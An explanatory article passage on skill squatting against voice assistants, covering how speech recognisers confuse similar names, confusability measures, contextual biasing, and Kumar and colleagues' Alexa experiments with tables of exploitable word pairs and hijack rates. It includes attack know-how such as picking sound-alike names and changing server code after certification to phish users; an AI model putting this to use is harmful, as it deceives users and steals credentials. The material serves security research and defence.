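# Sound-alike names as an attack on speech recognition

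## How a spoken name starts a third-party application

A voice assistant is software that takes spoken requests and answers aloud, usually through a smart speaker or a phone. Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant do some jobs themselves, such as setting timers and reporting the weather, and hand others to applications written by outside developers. Amazon calls these applications "skills". Google called them "actions", but researchers mostly use "skill" for both. A user starts a skill by speaking its invocation name, as in "Alexa, open daily quotes".

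The assistant's recogniser turns recorded speech into text, and the assistant uses the name in that text to find the skill. If the recogniser gets the name wrong and somebody has registered a skill under the name it wrote down, the wrong skill can start. In skill squatting, an attacker exploits this error by registering a squatting name, which the recogniser confuses with the target name that users mean to say. Requests meant for the target can then start the attacker's skill. Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2018) named the attack skill squatting in *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*. Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2018) called it voice squatting in *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills*.

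### One request, from microphone to reply

A smart speaker listens continuously for its wake word, such as "Alexa". It processes only that word locally and sends whatever follows to the provider's cloud, according to *Smart Home Personal Assistants* (Edu, Such and Suarez-Tangil, 2019), a survey of security research on these devices. For a time, some Echo owners could keep their recordings on the device, but Amazon withdrew that option on 28 March 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*.

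The recogniser transcribes the recording in the cloud, and other software splits the sentence into parts. In "Hey Google, talk to personal chef", an example from Zhang and colleagues, the wake word is "Hey Google", the trigger phrase is "talk to" and the invocation name is "personal chef". Amazon's *Choose the Invocation Name for a Custom Skill* lists three patterns for English-speaking users: the name with a request ("ask Daily Horoscopes for Gemini"), the name after a word such as "open", or the name alone. In each pattern, only the invocation name distinguishes one developer's skill from another's.

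A skill's invocation name may also differ from its name in the store. Amazon's *Tips for Choosing an Invocation Name for Your Alexa Custom Skill* (2016) told developers that the two need not match, and asked them to choose a memorable name that Alexa would recognise accurately. Zhang and colleagues found a skill with the store name "Scryb" and the invocation name "scribe", and another, "The Dog Feeder", that users start by saying "the dog".

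The cloud service now has to pick a skill. Edu and colleagues report that by default it looks first for a built-in skill and turns to those from outside developers only when it finds none. It can also pick a skill when the user doesn't name one. For example, a customer who says "Alexa, remove an ink stain" may be sent to a suitable skill, and Amazon has told developers that millions of customers use skills this way every month. Skill squatting concerns requests in which the user does say a name.

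The skill is a web service running on a server that the developer controls. Amazon's *What is the Alexa Skills Kit?*, last updated in July 2024, describes how Alexa sends that server a short structured message in JSON format and waits for an answer. The message names an intent, which is one of the actions the developer has defined in advance along with sample sentences that trigger it. In the horoscope example, the intent might be "get horoscope", with "Gemini" as the detail to fill in. The message in a worked example from Amazon also includes the time, the user's language setting, whether the device has a screen, and an anonymised user number that stays the same within one skill but differs between skills. *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues, 2021) points out that skills never get the raw audio.

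The server sends its answer as text to Amazon's cloud, which turns it into speech in the same voice for every skill. The speaker then plays it.

A recognition error therefore happens early, and every later step can still work correctly. The squatting skill receives a well-formed request. The target skill's developer has no failed request to investigate, because nothing reaches their server.

### How this differs from a phone's app store

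A phone user who wants an app looks it up, sees its icon, developer's name and some reviews, installs it, and from then on opens it by tapping the icon. An impostor app has to look genuine to the user only once, at installation.

When Amazon opened Alexa to outside developers in 2015, users had to enable each skill in the companion app or their online account, and from 2016 they could also do so by voice. In April 2017, *Amazon Just Made Alexa Easier to Use* (Pullen, 2017) reported that a user could say "Alexa, open Ted Talks" and hear a lecture without having enabled anything. Google already worked this way. Voicebot's *You No Longer Need to Enable Alexa Skills To Access Them* compared Google's approach to the web, where everything is immediately available to anyone who knows where to go. Amazon's change made skills more convenient to use, but it removed the one step where users were likely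 to look at a skill before talking to it.

Alexa skills need not have unique invocation names either. Zhang and colleagues counted 66 skills called "cat facts". In January 2020, Lentzsch and colleagues collected the skills in seven national stores. In the American store, 9,948 of the 58,725 skills shared an invocation name with at least one other skill, including 81 that used "space facts".

Amazon does not publish how Alexa chooses among skills with the same name, so Lentzsch and colleagues tested pairs of them. They played each shared name to an Echo in a synthetic voice, using three new accounts, and recorded which skill started. Across 50 pairs that differed in their number of ratings, the odds favoured the skill with more ratings by a factor of 16. But the ratings may be a result of Alexa's choice rather than its cause, since a skill that starts automatically also appears in the user's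 companion app, where it is easy to rate. To check, they published two skills of their own under one name. Alexa started the newer one on all three accounts, and continued to do so after 12 volunteers had rated and reviewed the older one.

An attacker who copies a name exactly is relying on how Amazon chooses between applications with the same name, which nobody outside Amazon understands. Google did not allow duplicate invocation names. A sound-alike avoids both problems because its spelling is new. It can pass as a unique name, and when the recogniser produces that spelling, only one application matches.

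The user may have no screen to show which skill has opened. The early Echo and Google Home speakers had no touchscreen, and Amazon still describes visuals as something a skill "might include". Google Assistant announced a skill by name as it started, but this helps users notice a squatting name only if it sounds different from the target.

### Writing down how a name sounds

Researchers need to compare sounds to measure how close two names are, because spelling is a poor guide. They usually compare phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish one word from another. "Luck" and "lock" differ only in the vowel, so those two vowels are separate phonemes of English.

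ARPAbet is a way of writing English phonemes in plain letters. Kumar and colleagues use a version with 39 phonemes. AH stands for the vowel of "hut" and AA for the vowel of "odd", so "luck" becomes L AH K and "lock" becomes L AA K.

A program can look up how a word sounds in the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary, from Carnegie Mellon University, which lists North American pronunciations of English words. The entry for "natural" is N AE1 CH ER0 AH0 L, where the digits mark the stress on each vowel. One release has 127,069 entries, according to the documentation of NLTK, a software library for language processing. Of these, 119,400 have a single pronunciation and the rest have two or more. Many of the variants come from fast speech. Brand names and invented words are often missing, and for those a program has to estimate the pronunciation from the spelling.

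Homophones are words with identical pronunciations, such as "sail" and "sale", both S EY L. A recogniser can't tell them apart by sound, so it has to choose the spelling by other means. Near-homophones, such as "luck" and "lock", differ slightly in sound, so an attacker who uses one needs the recogniser to miss the difference.

Edit distance puts a number on "small". It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. Write D(i, j) for the distance between the first i phonemes of one word and the first j of the other. Reaching an empty sequence from i phonemes takes i deletions, so D(i, 0) = i, and likewise D(0, j) = j. Every other value follows from its neighbours:

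D(i, j) = min{ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c }

Here c is 0 if the two phonemes at positions i and j match and 1 if they differ. For "luck" and "lock" the values are:

| | (empty) | L | AA | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(empty)** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **L** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **AH** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **K** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The answer, 1, is in the bottom right corner. The path with the lowest total follows the diagonal. Matching L with L adds 0, changing AH to AA adds 1, and matching K with K adds 0.

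The same calculation on letters can mislead. "Sail" and "sale" are two letter edits apart but have the same phonemes. "Facts" and "fax" are three letter edits apart but only one phoneme edit apart, since dropping the T from F AE K T S gives F AE K S. A store that compared only spellings would rate both pairs as less alike than "luck" and "lock", which are one letter edit apart.

Plain edit distance counts every change equally, so "lush" (L AH SH) is exactly as far from "luck" as "lock" is, though a listener is unlikely to find the two pairs equally confusing. Weighted phoneme distance corrects for this by giving less weight to changes between similar sounds.

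### What the attacker controls

Zhang and colleagues assume only that the attacker can build a skill and get it into the store. The attacker chooses the invocation name and writes the code on the server, but cannot access the user's device, the recording or the recogniser. The researchers also assume that the assistant's provider is honest.

In earlier attacks, researchers hid commands in distorted speech, songs or ultrasound. Someone had to play that audio to the victim's device, in one ultrasound attack from within 1.75 metres. A skill squatter does not need to play audio or be near the device, because the user's ordinary speech triggers the attack.

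The attack most closely resembles typosquatting, in which someone registers a misspelled web address and receives the visitors who mistype the real one. Kumar and colleagues make this comparison but note that typosquatting depends on a user's mistake, whereas a user can say the right name clearly and still open the wrong application. Advising users to be careful therefore does little to prevent the attack.

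Amazon reviews skills before it publishes them. Its guide *Design the Invocation Name for Your Skill*, updated in October 2025, asks for phonetically distinct names and recommends saying the name many times to see how often the skill starts. The test is meant to help developers make their skills easy to reach, but a squatter can use it to find a name that captures another skill's users. Amazon's rules may also hurt the target, because a developer who discovers a squatter cannot change the invocation name of a skill that Amazon has already certified and published.

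### What a hijacked request can lead to

The attacker learns little from a stolen request alone, only that an anonymous user asked for something at a certain time. The harm comes from what the skill then says to a user who believes they are talking to a different one.

A third-party skill can ask for private details. Zhang and colleagues list genuine skills that need a phone number, home address or email address to work, so a user of one of these would expect the question. Users also can't tell from the voice whether an outside developer or Amazon is asking, because both use the same one. A skill can also change what it asks after it passes the review before publication. Lentzsch and colleagues published a trip planner that passed certification, then changed the code on their server so that it asked for a phone number, supposedly to text the itinerary. Amazon's rules required no new review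 because only the server code had changed.

A running Alexa skill can display cards, which are short messages in the companion app. An impostor could use them for phishing, which means tricking people into handing over passwords or similar secrets. Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2019) examined the case of American Express, whose skill let customers check balances and transfer money. The real skill sends users who have not signed in to a login prompt on their phone. The researchers built a card that looked nearly identical, and found a sound-alike name that Alexa selected over the genuine one in every case. They ran their attacks in a developer environment, so no customer saw the fake card, and it is unknown how many people would have typed in a password.

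Lentzsch and colleagues suggest that confusion between "lincoln way", a real skill, and a hypothetical "lincoln weigh" could let an attacker unlock a car. Starting the wrong skill would not be enough, because the impostor has no connection to the car. The attacker would first have to use it to trick the owner into revealing their login details, which makes this another, more serious case of phishing.

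A squatting skill can also hurt the genuine developer. Zhang and colleagues observe that if the squatting skill works badly, users may blame the skill they thought they had opened and leave it poor reviews, which benefits its competitors. This kind of confusion can happen without an attacker. Kumar and colleagues found a complaint on the store page of "Phish Geek", a skill about the rock band Phish, from a user who had wanted facts about the band but got facts about fish. A separate skill called "Fish Geek" offers facts about fish, and the researchers had no evidence that its developer intended any confusion.

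## Why speech recognisers confuse distinct phrases

No two recordings of a phrase are identical, even from the same speaker, so a recogniser has to estimate which words most probably produced the sound rather than look the recording up in a table of known phrases. Sometimes the estimate is wrong, and skill squatting exploits those errors.

### Sound and expectation

For decades, recognisers made this estimate by combining two probabilities. Write A for the audio and W for a possible sequence of words. The recogniser needs the W with the highest P(W | A), the probability of the words given the audio. Bayes' rule turns this into quantities that are easier to estimate:

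P(W | A) = P(A | W) × P(W) / P(A)

P(A) is the same for every candidate, so it cannot affect which one wins. That leaves:

best W = the W that maximises P(A | W) × P(W)

An acoustic model supplies P(A | W), the probability that someone saying W would produce this audio. A language model supplies P(W), the prior probability that someone would say W, which it learns from large amounts of text.

Suppose a user says "wet", and the audio favours "wet" over "what" by 3 to 1. Suppose also that "what" is 20 times likelier beforehand, because it is a much commoner word. These numbers are invented, but the calculation is the real one:

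P(what | A) / P(wet | A) = (1/3) × (20/1) ≈ 6.7

The recogniser writes "what", at odds of about 6.7 to 1, even though the audio favours "wet". To get "wet", the user would have to say it clearly enough for the audio to favour it by more than 20 to 1, or use it in a sentence that raises its prior probability, such as "the grass is wet".

Priors still prevent far more errors than they cause. Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* describes an experiment by Lee and Chen, who changed the language model and kept the acoustic model the same. The recogniser's error rate was 7.4% when the language model predicted each word from the one before it, and 5.1% when it used the previous two words. The errors that priors do cause tend to replace rarer words with more common ones, which makes them easier for a squatter to predict and exploit.

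### Which words are hard to recognise

Goldwater, Jurafsky and Manning studied the output of two leading recognisers from 2004 on 72 telephone conversations in *Which words are hard to recognize?* (2010). The recognisers' word error rates, meaning the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken, were 18.8% and 17.0%. Recognisers have improved a great deal since, but the study is still useful for its account of which words were misrecognised. The researchers gave every word its own error score and fitted a statistical model to separate the effects of features that often occur together, such as being long and being rare.

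Errors rose steadily as words became less probable, both overall and given the two preceding words. They were more common in short words than in long ones, and in words spoken very quickly than in words that lasted slightly longer than average. The speaker's identity mattered more than any other single feature, even after the model allowed for vocabulary, pitch and speed, and both recognisers had trouble with the same people.

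Surprisingly, words with many homophones were no harder to recognise, and the number of words one phoneme away barely mattered. In conversation, the surrounding words usually show which word the speaker meant. The recognisers failed where the context fitted both candidates. Goldwater and colleagues call these "doubly confusable pairs", which are alike in both sound and prior probability. "They ask him" and "they asked him" sound almost the same and are equally good English, so neither the acoustic model nor the language model can separate them. "Him" and "them" caused similar trouble.

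Invocation names are especially vulnerable to this problem. Almost any name can follow "open", and the request often ends there, so the recogniser has little context. A target name and a squatting name that sound alike can easily be doubly confusable. If the squatting name consists of more common words, the recogniser may choose it over the target name, as it chose "what" over "wet".

### The main causes of confusion

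Some phonemes are easy to confuse because they differ only in a brief or quiet part of the sound. In 1955, the psychologists George Miller and Patricia Nicely played people syllables such as "pa", "ta" and "ka" through noise or filters and asked which consonant they had heard. Listeners confused these three syllables with one another much more than with "ma". Miller and Nicely set out the answers in tables with the spoken consonant down the side and the reported one along the top, so that correct answers lie on the diagonal and the other cells show which sounds people mistake for which. Such tables, now called confusion matrices, have been a standard tool of speech research ever since.

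Short words are easier to confuse because they have fewer phonemes. If noise hides one phoneme of "encyclopedia", no other English word fits the rest, but "on" and "off" have only two phonemes each, so losing one can make them indistinguishable. *Prediction of word confusabilities for speech recognition* (Roe and Riley, 1994) presented a tool that warned designers about such pairs, including "wait" and "eight", so that they could choose a vocabulary without them. This works when one company chooses all the words, but in a skill store thousands of developers choose names independently.

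Speech recognisers give rare and invented names a low prior probability. Older recognisers also had a fixed vocabulary, so they always transcribed a brand name outside it as something else, usually ordinary words that sounded similar.

Speakers rarely pause between words, so the recogniser also has to work out where each one begins and ends. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, a 2025 paper on recognisers' errors, gives the example of "A millimeter" transcribed as "Miller made her", which sounds similar but has no words in common with the original.

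Recognisers sometimes hear a name correctly but misspell it. In *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026) tested recognisers on San Francisco street names and accepted "Caesar Chavez" for "Cesar Chavez" and "Monterrey" for "Monterey". A person would understand either misspelling, but software that looks up a skill by its exact spelling could find a different skill or none.

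Accents change the sounds themselves. Across the 15 models that Zhou and colleagues tested, accuracy was 64% for speakers whose primary language was English and 46% for those whose primary language was not. The researchers had checked the recordings by hand and thought that mispronounced names were unlikely to explain the errors. (Users do sometimes say the wrong name, but that is a separate problem from misrecognition.)

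Noise and distance matter for a device that sits across the room. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven current recognisers on recordings, all of them sold or released for transcription rather than as assistants. With a distant microphone and several people talking in the background, word error rates ran from 38.7% to 94.9%. But most of these errors were missing words, and a request missing the skill's name will probably fail rather than open somebody else's skill. Noise may therefore help a squatter less than those figures suggest.

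Finally, the result depends on which answers the recogniser can give. If it can only write "yes" or "no", it may turn a cough into one of them. If its list includes "fare" but not "fair", it cannot write "fair" when someone says "fare". If an assistant gives its recogniser a list of invocation names, each newly registered sound-alike would therefore add another name that the recogniser could write by mistake.

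### Calculating confusability without recordings

Harry Printz and Peder Olsen developed a way to calculate, without recording anyone speaking, how easily a recogniser will confuse two words. They wanted to estimate a recogniser's error rate on a new subject, according to *Hallucinated N Best Lists for Discriminative Language Modeling*, a later paper on simulating recognition errors. Both are among the inventors on an IBM patent for the method, *Determining and using acoustic confusability* (Axelrod, de Souza and colleagues, 2007).

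The method represents each word as a hidden Markov model, a chain of states that each produce short stretches of sound with set probabilities. To find how easily "wet" could pass for "what", it uses a "synthesizer model" of "wet" in place of recordings and scores it with an "evaluation model" of "what". It pairs each state of one model with each state of the other, fills a matrix with the probabilities of moving from pair to pair, weighted by how well the sounds match, and adds up all the routes from beginning to end. The total, written c(wet | what), measures how well the sound of "wet" fits the model of "what".

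Confusability alone does not say which word the recogniser will write, so the next step brings back the priors. The probability of recovering a word w from its own sound is:

P(w | sound of w) = c(w | w) × P(w) / Σ c(w | x) × P(x)

The sum runs over every word x in the vocabulary, including w. With the earlier numbers and a vocabulary of only two words, "wet" gets 3 × 1 = 3 and "what" gets 1 × 20 = 20, so the probability of recovering "wet" is 3/23, or about 13%.

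"Acoustic perplexity" is the inverse of this probability, averaged over a whole text with a geometric mean. It is 1 if the recogniser always gives the right word a probability of 1, and rises as the alternatives become more plausible. For "wet" it is 23/3, or about 7.7. The patent also describes a "synthetic acoustic word error rate", which estimates the error rate using the same confusabilities.

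Ordinary perplexity measures only how well a language model predicts correct text. *Acoustic Sensitive Language Model Perplexity for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2006) explains why this is a poor guide to recognition errors. During recognition, the language model has to choose among the alternatives that the acoustic model produces, and most words are never serious candidates.

Confusion often runs mainly in one direction. In the example, the recogniser usually transcribes "wet" as "what", but it would hardly ever transcribe "what" as "wet", because both the sound and the prior would favour "what". A squatter only needs the target name to be misrecognised as the squatting name. A measure that gives each pair a single score, such as plain edit distance, cannot show which direction is more likely.

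The models behind such a calculation may not match the recogniser that a company uses. *Efficient Empirical Computation and Utilization of Acoustic Confusability* (Printz and Chittar, 2015), a later patent application, describes a measure derived from evidence of how a recogniser behaves.

### From two models to one

Most new recognisers no longer have separate acoustic and language models. They are "end-to-end" systems, in which one neural network goes from audio to text. The network writes a transcript one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Huber and Waibel (2026), in *How to Recognize New Words*, give the probability of a transcript as a product, which in the notation used here is:

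P(W | A) = P(w₁ | A) × P(w₂ | w₁, A) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂, A) × …

Each factor depends on both the audio and the text so far. The formula has no separate P(W), but the network still learns which words are common and which tend to follow one another, because it trains on transcripts of real speech. "What" therefore keeps an advantage over "wet", though engineers can no longer inspect or adjust that advantage directly. Since the network can build words from smaller pieces, it is not limited to a fixed vocabulary and can spell a name that was not in its training data, but it still treats unfamiliar names as improbable.

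Speech-capable language models feed the encoded audio into a large language model already trained on huge amounts of text, so they have learned more names and can use instructions about the situation. *LOGIC* (2026), a paper on adapting these models to particular names, notes that they still often struggle with personal contacts, technical terms and obscure places.

Speech recognisers' knowledge of text can also lead them away from the sound. *Phoneme-Guided Initialization for LLM-based Speech Recognition* (2026) distinguishes fluent transcripts that sound nothing like the recording from transcripts with the right sound but the wrong written form. The researchers prepared the language model with phonemes and compared its errors with those of models without this preparation. In all fifteen comparisons in Mandarin and Japanese, which have many homophones, homophones made up a larger share of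 the remaining substitutions as other errors became less common.

*Mandarin Humorous Homophone Recognition and Disambiguation in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that a speech-capable language model given only instructions to fix homophones had difficulty finding the doubtful words and could replace correct words with wrong ones. Many of the remaining errors of Qwen3-ASR, a strong recent recogniser, involved easily confused written forms, such as two ways of writing the Mandarin word for "part".

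### How often current recognisers get names wrong

A speech recogniser can have a low overall error rate and still get many names wrong, because names are a small share of what people say. In the English messages that Mansoor and colleagues used, names made up 183 of 10,776 words. The recognisers wrote between 81% and 95% of names correctly, compared with 88% to 97% of other words. Deepgram's Nova-3 had the largest gap, 9.7 percentage points, and the only one that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Even that gap added about 0.2 percentage points to its word error rate. One person read all the messages, and the names included familiar ones such as "Maria", so the test may understate the difficulty of unusual names.

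Zhou and colleagues found much higher error rates. Their 78 participants said "I'm on" followed by a street name, and the models, including small and older ones, got 44% of the names wrong on average. Whisper-Large, the biggest version of OpenAI's open recogniser in the test, got 27% of the names wrong, although its word error rate was 14%. Requests to open a skill are more like these recordings than like dictated messages, because they are short and the name is often unusual.

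The pattern extends to other items that a transcript must get exactly right. *VoiceCodeBench* (2026) tested 19 recognisers on such items and found that they failed in 4,713 of 28,158 cases, about one in six. Word error rate was a poor guide to performance on these items, and the recogniser with the lowest rate came twelfth.

Huber and Waibel measured how much more often the same recogniser gets rare words wrong. On YouTube recordings, an older large version of Whisper had an error rate of 48% on words that appeared in only one video, and 5% on everything else. On audiobooks, the error rates were 23% and under 3%.

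These studies show that recognisers that are excellent on ordinary sentences can still be unreliable on names. None of the studies tested the recognisers behind Alexa or Google Assistant on invocation names, so their results cannot be used to estimate how often a particular skill request goes wrong today.

### Telling the recogniser which names to expect

One remedy is contextual biasing, which gives the recogniser a list of expected words and makes it more likely to output them. Production recognisers have used it since at least 2015. In the two-part account, it raises P(W) for the listed words.

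In an example from Google Cloud's *Improve transcription results with model adaptation*, the recogniser transcribes a recording of "The word is fare" with "fair". A developer can list "fare" and give it a "boost", a number that sets how strongly the recogniser favours it. The recogniser may then write "fare" instead. According to the documentation, a higher boost can also make the word appear when nobody said it.

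Huber and Waibel tested how well such lists work. They added two biasing methods to Whisper and compared them with three speech-capable language models, which received the list in their written instructions. The table gives error rates on the rare words in the YouTube recordings. The last column shows the rates when the list also contained 250 words that did not belong to the recording.

| System | No list | Right words only | Right words plus 250 others |
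|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, method A | 48.1% | 16.9% | 17.2% |
| Whisper, method B | 48.1% | 5.7% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 56.8% | 24.5% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 51.6% | 5.1% | 27.0% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | 60.2% | 4.2% | 27.9% |

A short, accurate list removed more than half of the errors for every system. With a long list, the language models lost much of the benefit, while the dedicated methods kept nearly all of it. The language models also did better when the right word came near the start of the list, even though the order was arbitrary.

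Long lists can harm the rest of the transcript too. *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026) gave another speech-capable model lists of 100 and 500 words. With the longer list, its overall error rate rose from 2.4% to 6.0% on one set of audiobook recordings and from 5.6% to 13.8% on another. Supplying all of the tens of thousands of names in a skill store would be a much harder test. However, *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) cites a system that first searches an inventory of 200,000 entries for the relevant ones.

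The same paper describes the main fault of biasing, "over-biasing", in which the recogniser inserts a listed word that nobody said. In Huber and Waibel's test on company earnings calls, method B's error rate on rare words rose from 19% to 29% when the list held 250 wrong words and none of the right ones. Most of the extra errors were insertions. A separate language model that corrects the transcript afterwards can also write names that nobody said, as *LOGIC* points out.

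Biasing also works less well when a name's spelling is a poor guide to its sound. *Context Biasing for Pronunciation-Orthography Mismatch in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) examined words that a recogniser still missed even when they were on its list. Replacing known wrong versions with the right word reduced errors on these words by 44% to 58%. This assumes that nobody ever means the wrong version. If another developer has registered it as an invocation name, the automatic replacement would misdirect that skill's users.

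A list helps against squatting only if it favours the target. If "fare" and "fair" are both on it with equal weight, the recogniser can still confuse them. *REFRAMED* (2026), a study of spoken descriptions for films, still found errors in homophones and unusually spelled character names after the researchers had supplied the characters' names. Zhou and colleagues gave some of their models all 29 street names in advance, and average accuracy was still only 76%.

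### Errors that better recognition can remove

Near-homophones differ in sound, so a better recogniser can distinguish them. If an improved acoustic model favoured "wet" over "what" by 60 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, "wet" would be three times as probable overall, despite its lower prior.

Extra training can produce similar improvements for names. Zhou and colleagues used speech synthesis to produce fewer than 1,000 recordings of street names in varied accents, then trained a small version of Whisper on them. Its accuracy more than doubled for speakers whose primary language was not English, and rose by 60% for those who had English and another primary language. But when the test used different street names from the training recordings, overall accuracy rose only from about 40% to 46%. Most of the benefit came from training on the particular names, which limits the method's usefulness for a store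 where new names appear all the time.

Exact homophones are different. Any recording of "sail" fits "sale" equally well, so P(A | sail) and P(A | sale) are equal and cancel out:

P(sail | A) / P(sale | A) = P(sail) / P(sale)

The audio has dropped out of the comparison. A quieter room, a better microphone or clearer speech makes no difference.

Suppose the recogniser gives "sale" a prior of 60% and "sail" 40%. It picks the more likely word, so it writes "sale" every time, even when the user means "sail". If the target skill's name uses the less likely spelling and the assistant looks for an exact match, a squatter who registers the other spelling could receive every request meant for that skill.

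Whether two words are exact homophones also depends on the speaker. Many North Americans pronounce "cot" and "caught" identically, while others use different vowels. A better recogniser could learn to separate the two words only for speakers who pronounce them differently.

The assistant needs information beyond the sound of the name to resolve a true homophone. The rest of the request may help, since someone who asks for the wind speed is more likely to want "sail" than "sale". If the user says only "open" and the name, the assistant has to use something else, such as which skills that person has used before, or ask which one they meant.

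## Repeated recognition errors on Alexa and the first skill squatting tests

A squatter needs to know which words a particular recogniser gets wrong, and whether it makes the same mistake each time. Amazon does not publish Alexa's errors, so Kumar and colleagues measured them in January 2018. They then tested whether the errors could send a request to the wrong skill.

### Using a skill to collect transcripts

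Alexa had no service for transcribing audio files, but it did let a skill receive the literal words a user had spoken. The researchers built a skill called "Record This" that returned those words. Their program first opened the skill by name, so that Amazon routed the rest of the session to the researchers' server. It then submitted recordings one at a time. Alexa transcribed each recording and passed the text to the skill, which returned it through Alexa to the program. The program stored the result next to the word the speaker had actually said. This required no access to the recogniser's inner workings.

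The recordings came from the Nationwide Speech Project, a collection for studying American dialects. It includes five male and five female speakers from each of six regions: New England, the Mid-Atlantic, the North, the Midland, the South and the West. Kumar and colleagues used 188 single words from each speaker, 76 with one syllable, such as "mice", and 112 with more, such as "nectarine".

*The Nationwide Speech Project* (Clopper and Pisoni, 2006) describes recording conditions that were close to ideal. Speakers sat in a sound-attenuated booth with a microphone about an inch from the mouth, and repeated any word that they had misread or that a noise had interrupted. Students at the same university had rated all the words as highly familiar. Noise, reading mistakes and obscure words therefore can't explain many of Alexa's errors. Some errors probably occurred because each recording contained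 only one word, which gave Alexa no context.

Alexa did not always give the same transcript for the same file. Kumar and colleagues suggest that Amazon may have been running several versions at once, updating its models or handling a heavy load, but they did not investigate. Instead, they submitted each recording 50 times, making 573,000 requests in 24 hours. They count 11,460 recordings, although 60 speakers and 188 words should give 11,280. Alexa answered all but 681 of the requests and got the word right in 68.9% of its answers.

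The repeats show how stable Alexa's response to a recording was, but the number of people in the study was still 60.

Accuracy varied widely from word to word. Alexa transcribed "forecast", "robin" and "tiger" correctly every time, but got about 9% of the words wrong every time. Most of the words it did worst on had one syllable, such as "coal", "lung" and "main", though it transcribed "good" correctly 99.9% of the time.

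### The most common error

A word that Alexa often gets wrong is of little use to a squatter if the mistakes are all different. Alexa never recognised "unadvised" and produced 147 different wrong transcripts for it, including "an advised" and "hundred biased". It never recognised "boil" either, but 94.3% of the wrong transcripts were "Boyle", so a squatter could cover nearly all of them with that one name.

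Kumar and colleagues call the wrong transcript that appears most often for a word its "most common error". They describe each word with two rates:

error rate = wrong transcripts / all transcripts

most-common-error rate = transcripts with the most common error / wrong transcripts

A word is "squattable" if both rates are above 50%. The table shows how the 188 words divide.

| | No single error makes up most of the mistakes | One error makes up most of the mistakes |
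|---|---|---|
| **Usually right** | 106 words (56.4%) | 40 words (21.3%) |
| **Usually wrong** | 18 words (9.6%) | 24 words (12.8%) |

The paper's introduction presents some of these percentages as shares of errors, but they are shares of words.

Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all transcripts that contain the most common error. This share is 94.3% for "boil" (100% × 94.3%) but 25% for a word that barely passes both thresholds (50% × 50%), so "squattable" words vary widely in how often they produce their most common error.

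The thresholds also leave out some words that would suit a squatter better. For example, a word that Alexa mistakes for the same wrong name 45% of the time fails the first threshold. Some of the 40 words in the top right of the table could be like this, so the 24 squattable words are not a complete list of the exploitable ones.

### What went wrong with the 24 words

Kumar and colleagues listed all 24 words with their most common errors when they presented the study. Sorted by cause, they are:

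| Cause | Number | Spoken word and most common error |
|---|---|---|
| Homophone | 8 | sail/sale, sell/cell, calm/com, main/Maine, boil/Boyle, con/Khan, outshine/Outshyne, accelerate/Xcelerate |
| One phoneme different | 10 | rip/rap, lung/lang, wet/what, bean/been, dull/doll, coal/call, luck/lock, dime/time, sweeten/Sweden, loud/louder |
| Compound split in two | 2 | outdoors/out doors, superhighway/super highway |
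| Misspelling | 1 | preferably/preferrably |
| No clear explanation | 3 | mill/no, full/four, earthy/Fi |

In seven of the ten one-phoneme errors, Alexa replaced one vowel with another. In two it confused D with T, and in "louder" it added a sound at the end. In both "dull" and "luck", it changed AH to AA. The researchers later used regularities like this to predict errors in words they had not recorded.

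Several of the errors replace a word with a more common one, such as "wet" with "what" and "dime" with "time". But in five of the homophone errors, Alexa replaced an ordinary word with the name of a person, state, band or company. For example, it replaced "main" with "Maine", although "main" is far more common in most written English. People often ask an assistant for music, people and places, and hardly anyone says "main" as a complete request, so Alexa's priors may have favoured names. The study did not test this explanation.

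For the three errors in the last row, the researchers listened to every recording and heard nothing that would account for them.

### From a wrong transcript to the wrong skill

All the errors so far had occurred inside a skill that was already open, but a hijack depends on an earlier step, when Alexa selects which skill to open. Kumar and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, using the confusable words as invocation names.

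They randomly divided the 60 speakers into two groups of 30 and looked for squattable words in the first group only. This gave 27 words instead of 24. Four were new (heal/he'll, lull/lol, meal/meow and tube/two) and "preferably" dropped out, so whether some words cross the thresholds depends on which speakers are in the sample.

For each of the 27 words, the researchers created two skills, one named after the word and the other after its most common error. They then built requests such as "Alexa, ask Boil hello" for each of the 30 speakers in the second group, submitted each request five times and recorded how often the squatting skill started. The test needed new speakers because the errors might have been peculiar to the people whose speech had revealed them.

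The squatting skill started at least once for 25 of the 27 pairs.

| Requests that started the squatting skill | Pairs |
|---|---|
| 100% | coal/call, lung/lang, sell/cell |
| 80–97% | heal/he'll, sail/sale, accelerate/Xcelerate, rip/rap, mill/no, con/Khan, luck/lock, lull/lol, dull/doll |
| 53–71% | outdoors/out doors, calm/com, dime/time, wet/what, sweeten/Sweden, earthy/Fi |
| 16–27% | full/four, outshine/Outshyne, superhighway/super highway, meal/meow, bean/been, tube/two |
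| 3.1% | main/Maine |
| 0% | boil/Boyle, loud/louder |

Succeeding at least once is a lenient standard when each pair had up to 150 chances, but the full results are still strong. The squatting skill received more than half of the requests for 18 of the 27 pairs, and the median pair succeeded 67.9% of the time. An attacker doesn't need to understand an error to exploit it, since even mill/no worked in 84.6% of cases.

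The results do not support using a word's transcription error rate to predict its hijack rate. Alexa's accuracy on "coal", "calm", "bean" and "main" had been 0.0% when speakers said them alone. When these words were used as invocation names, the squatting skill received 100%, 67.9%, 17.8% and 3.1% of the requests, respectively. It received none of the requests for "boil", which Alexa had transcribed as "Boyle" 94.3% of the time.

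A hijack normally takes two steps, so its probability is roughly:

P(hijack) = P(Alexa writes the squatting name) × P(Alexa starts the squatting skill, given that text)

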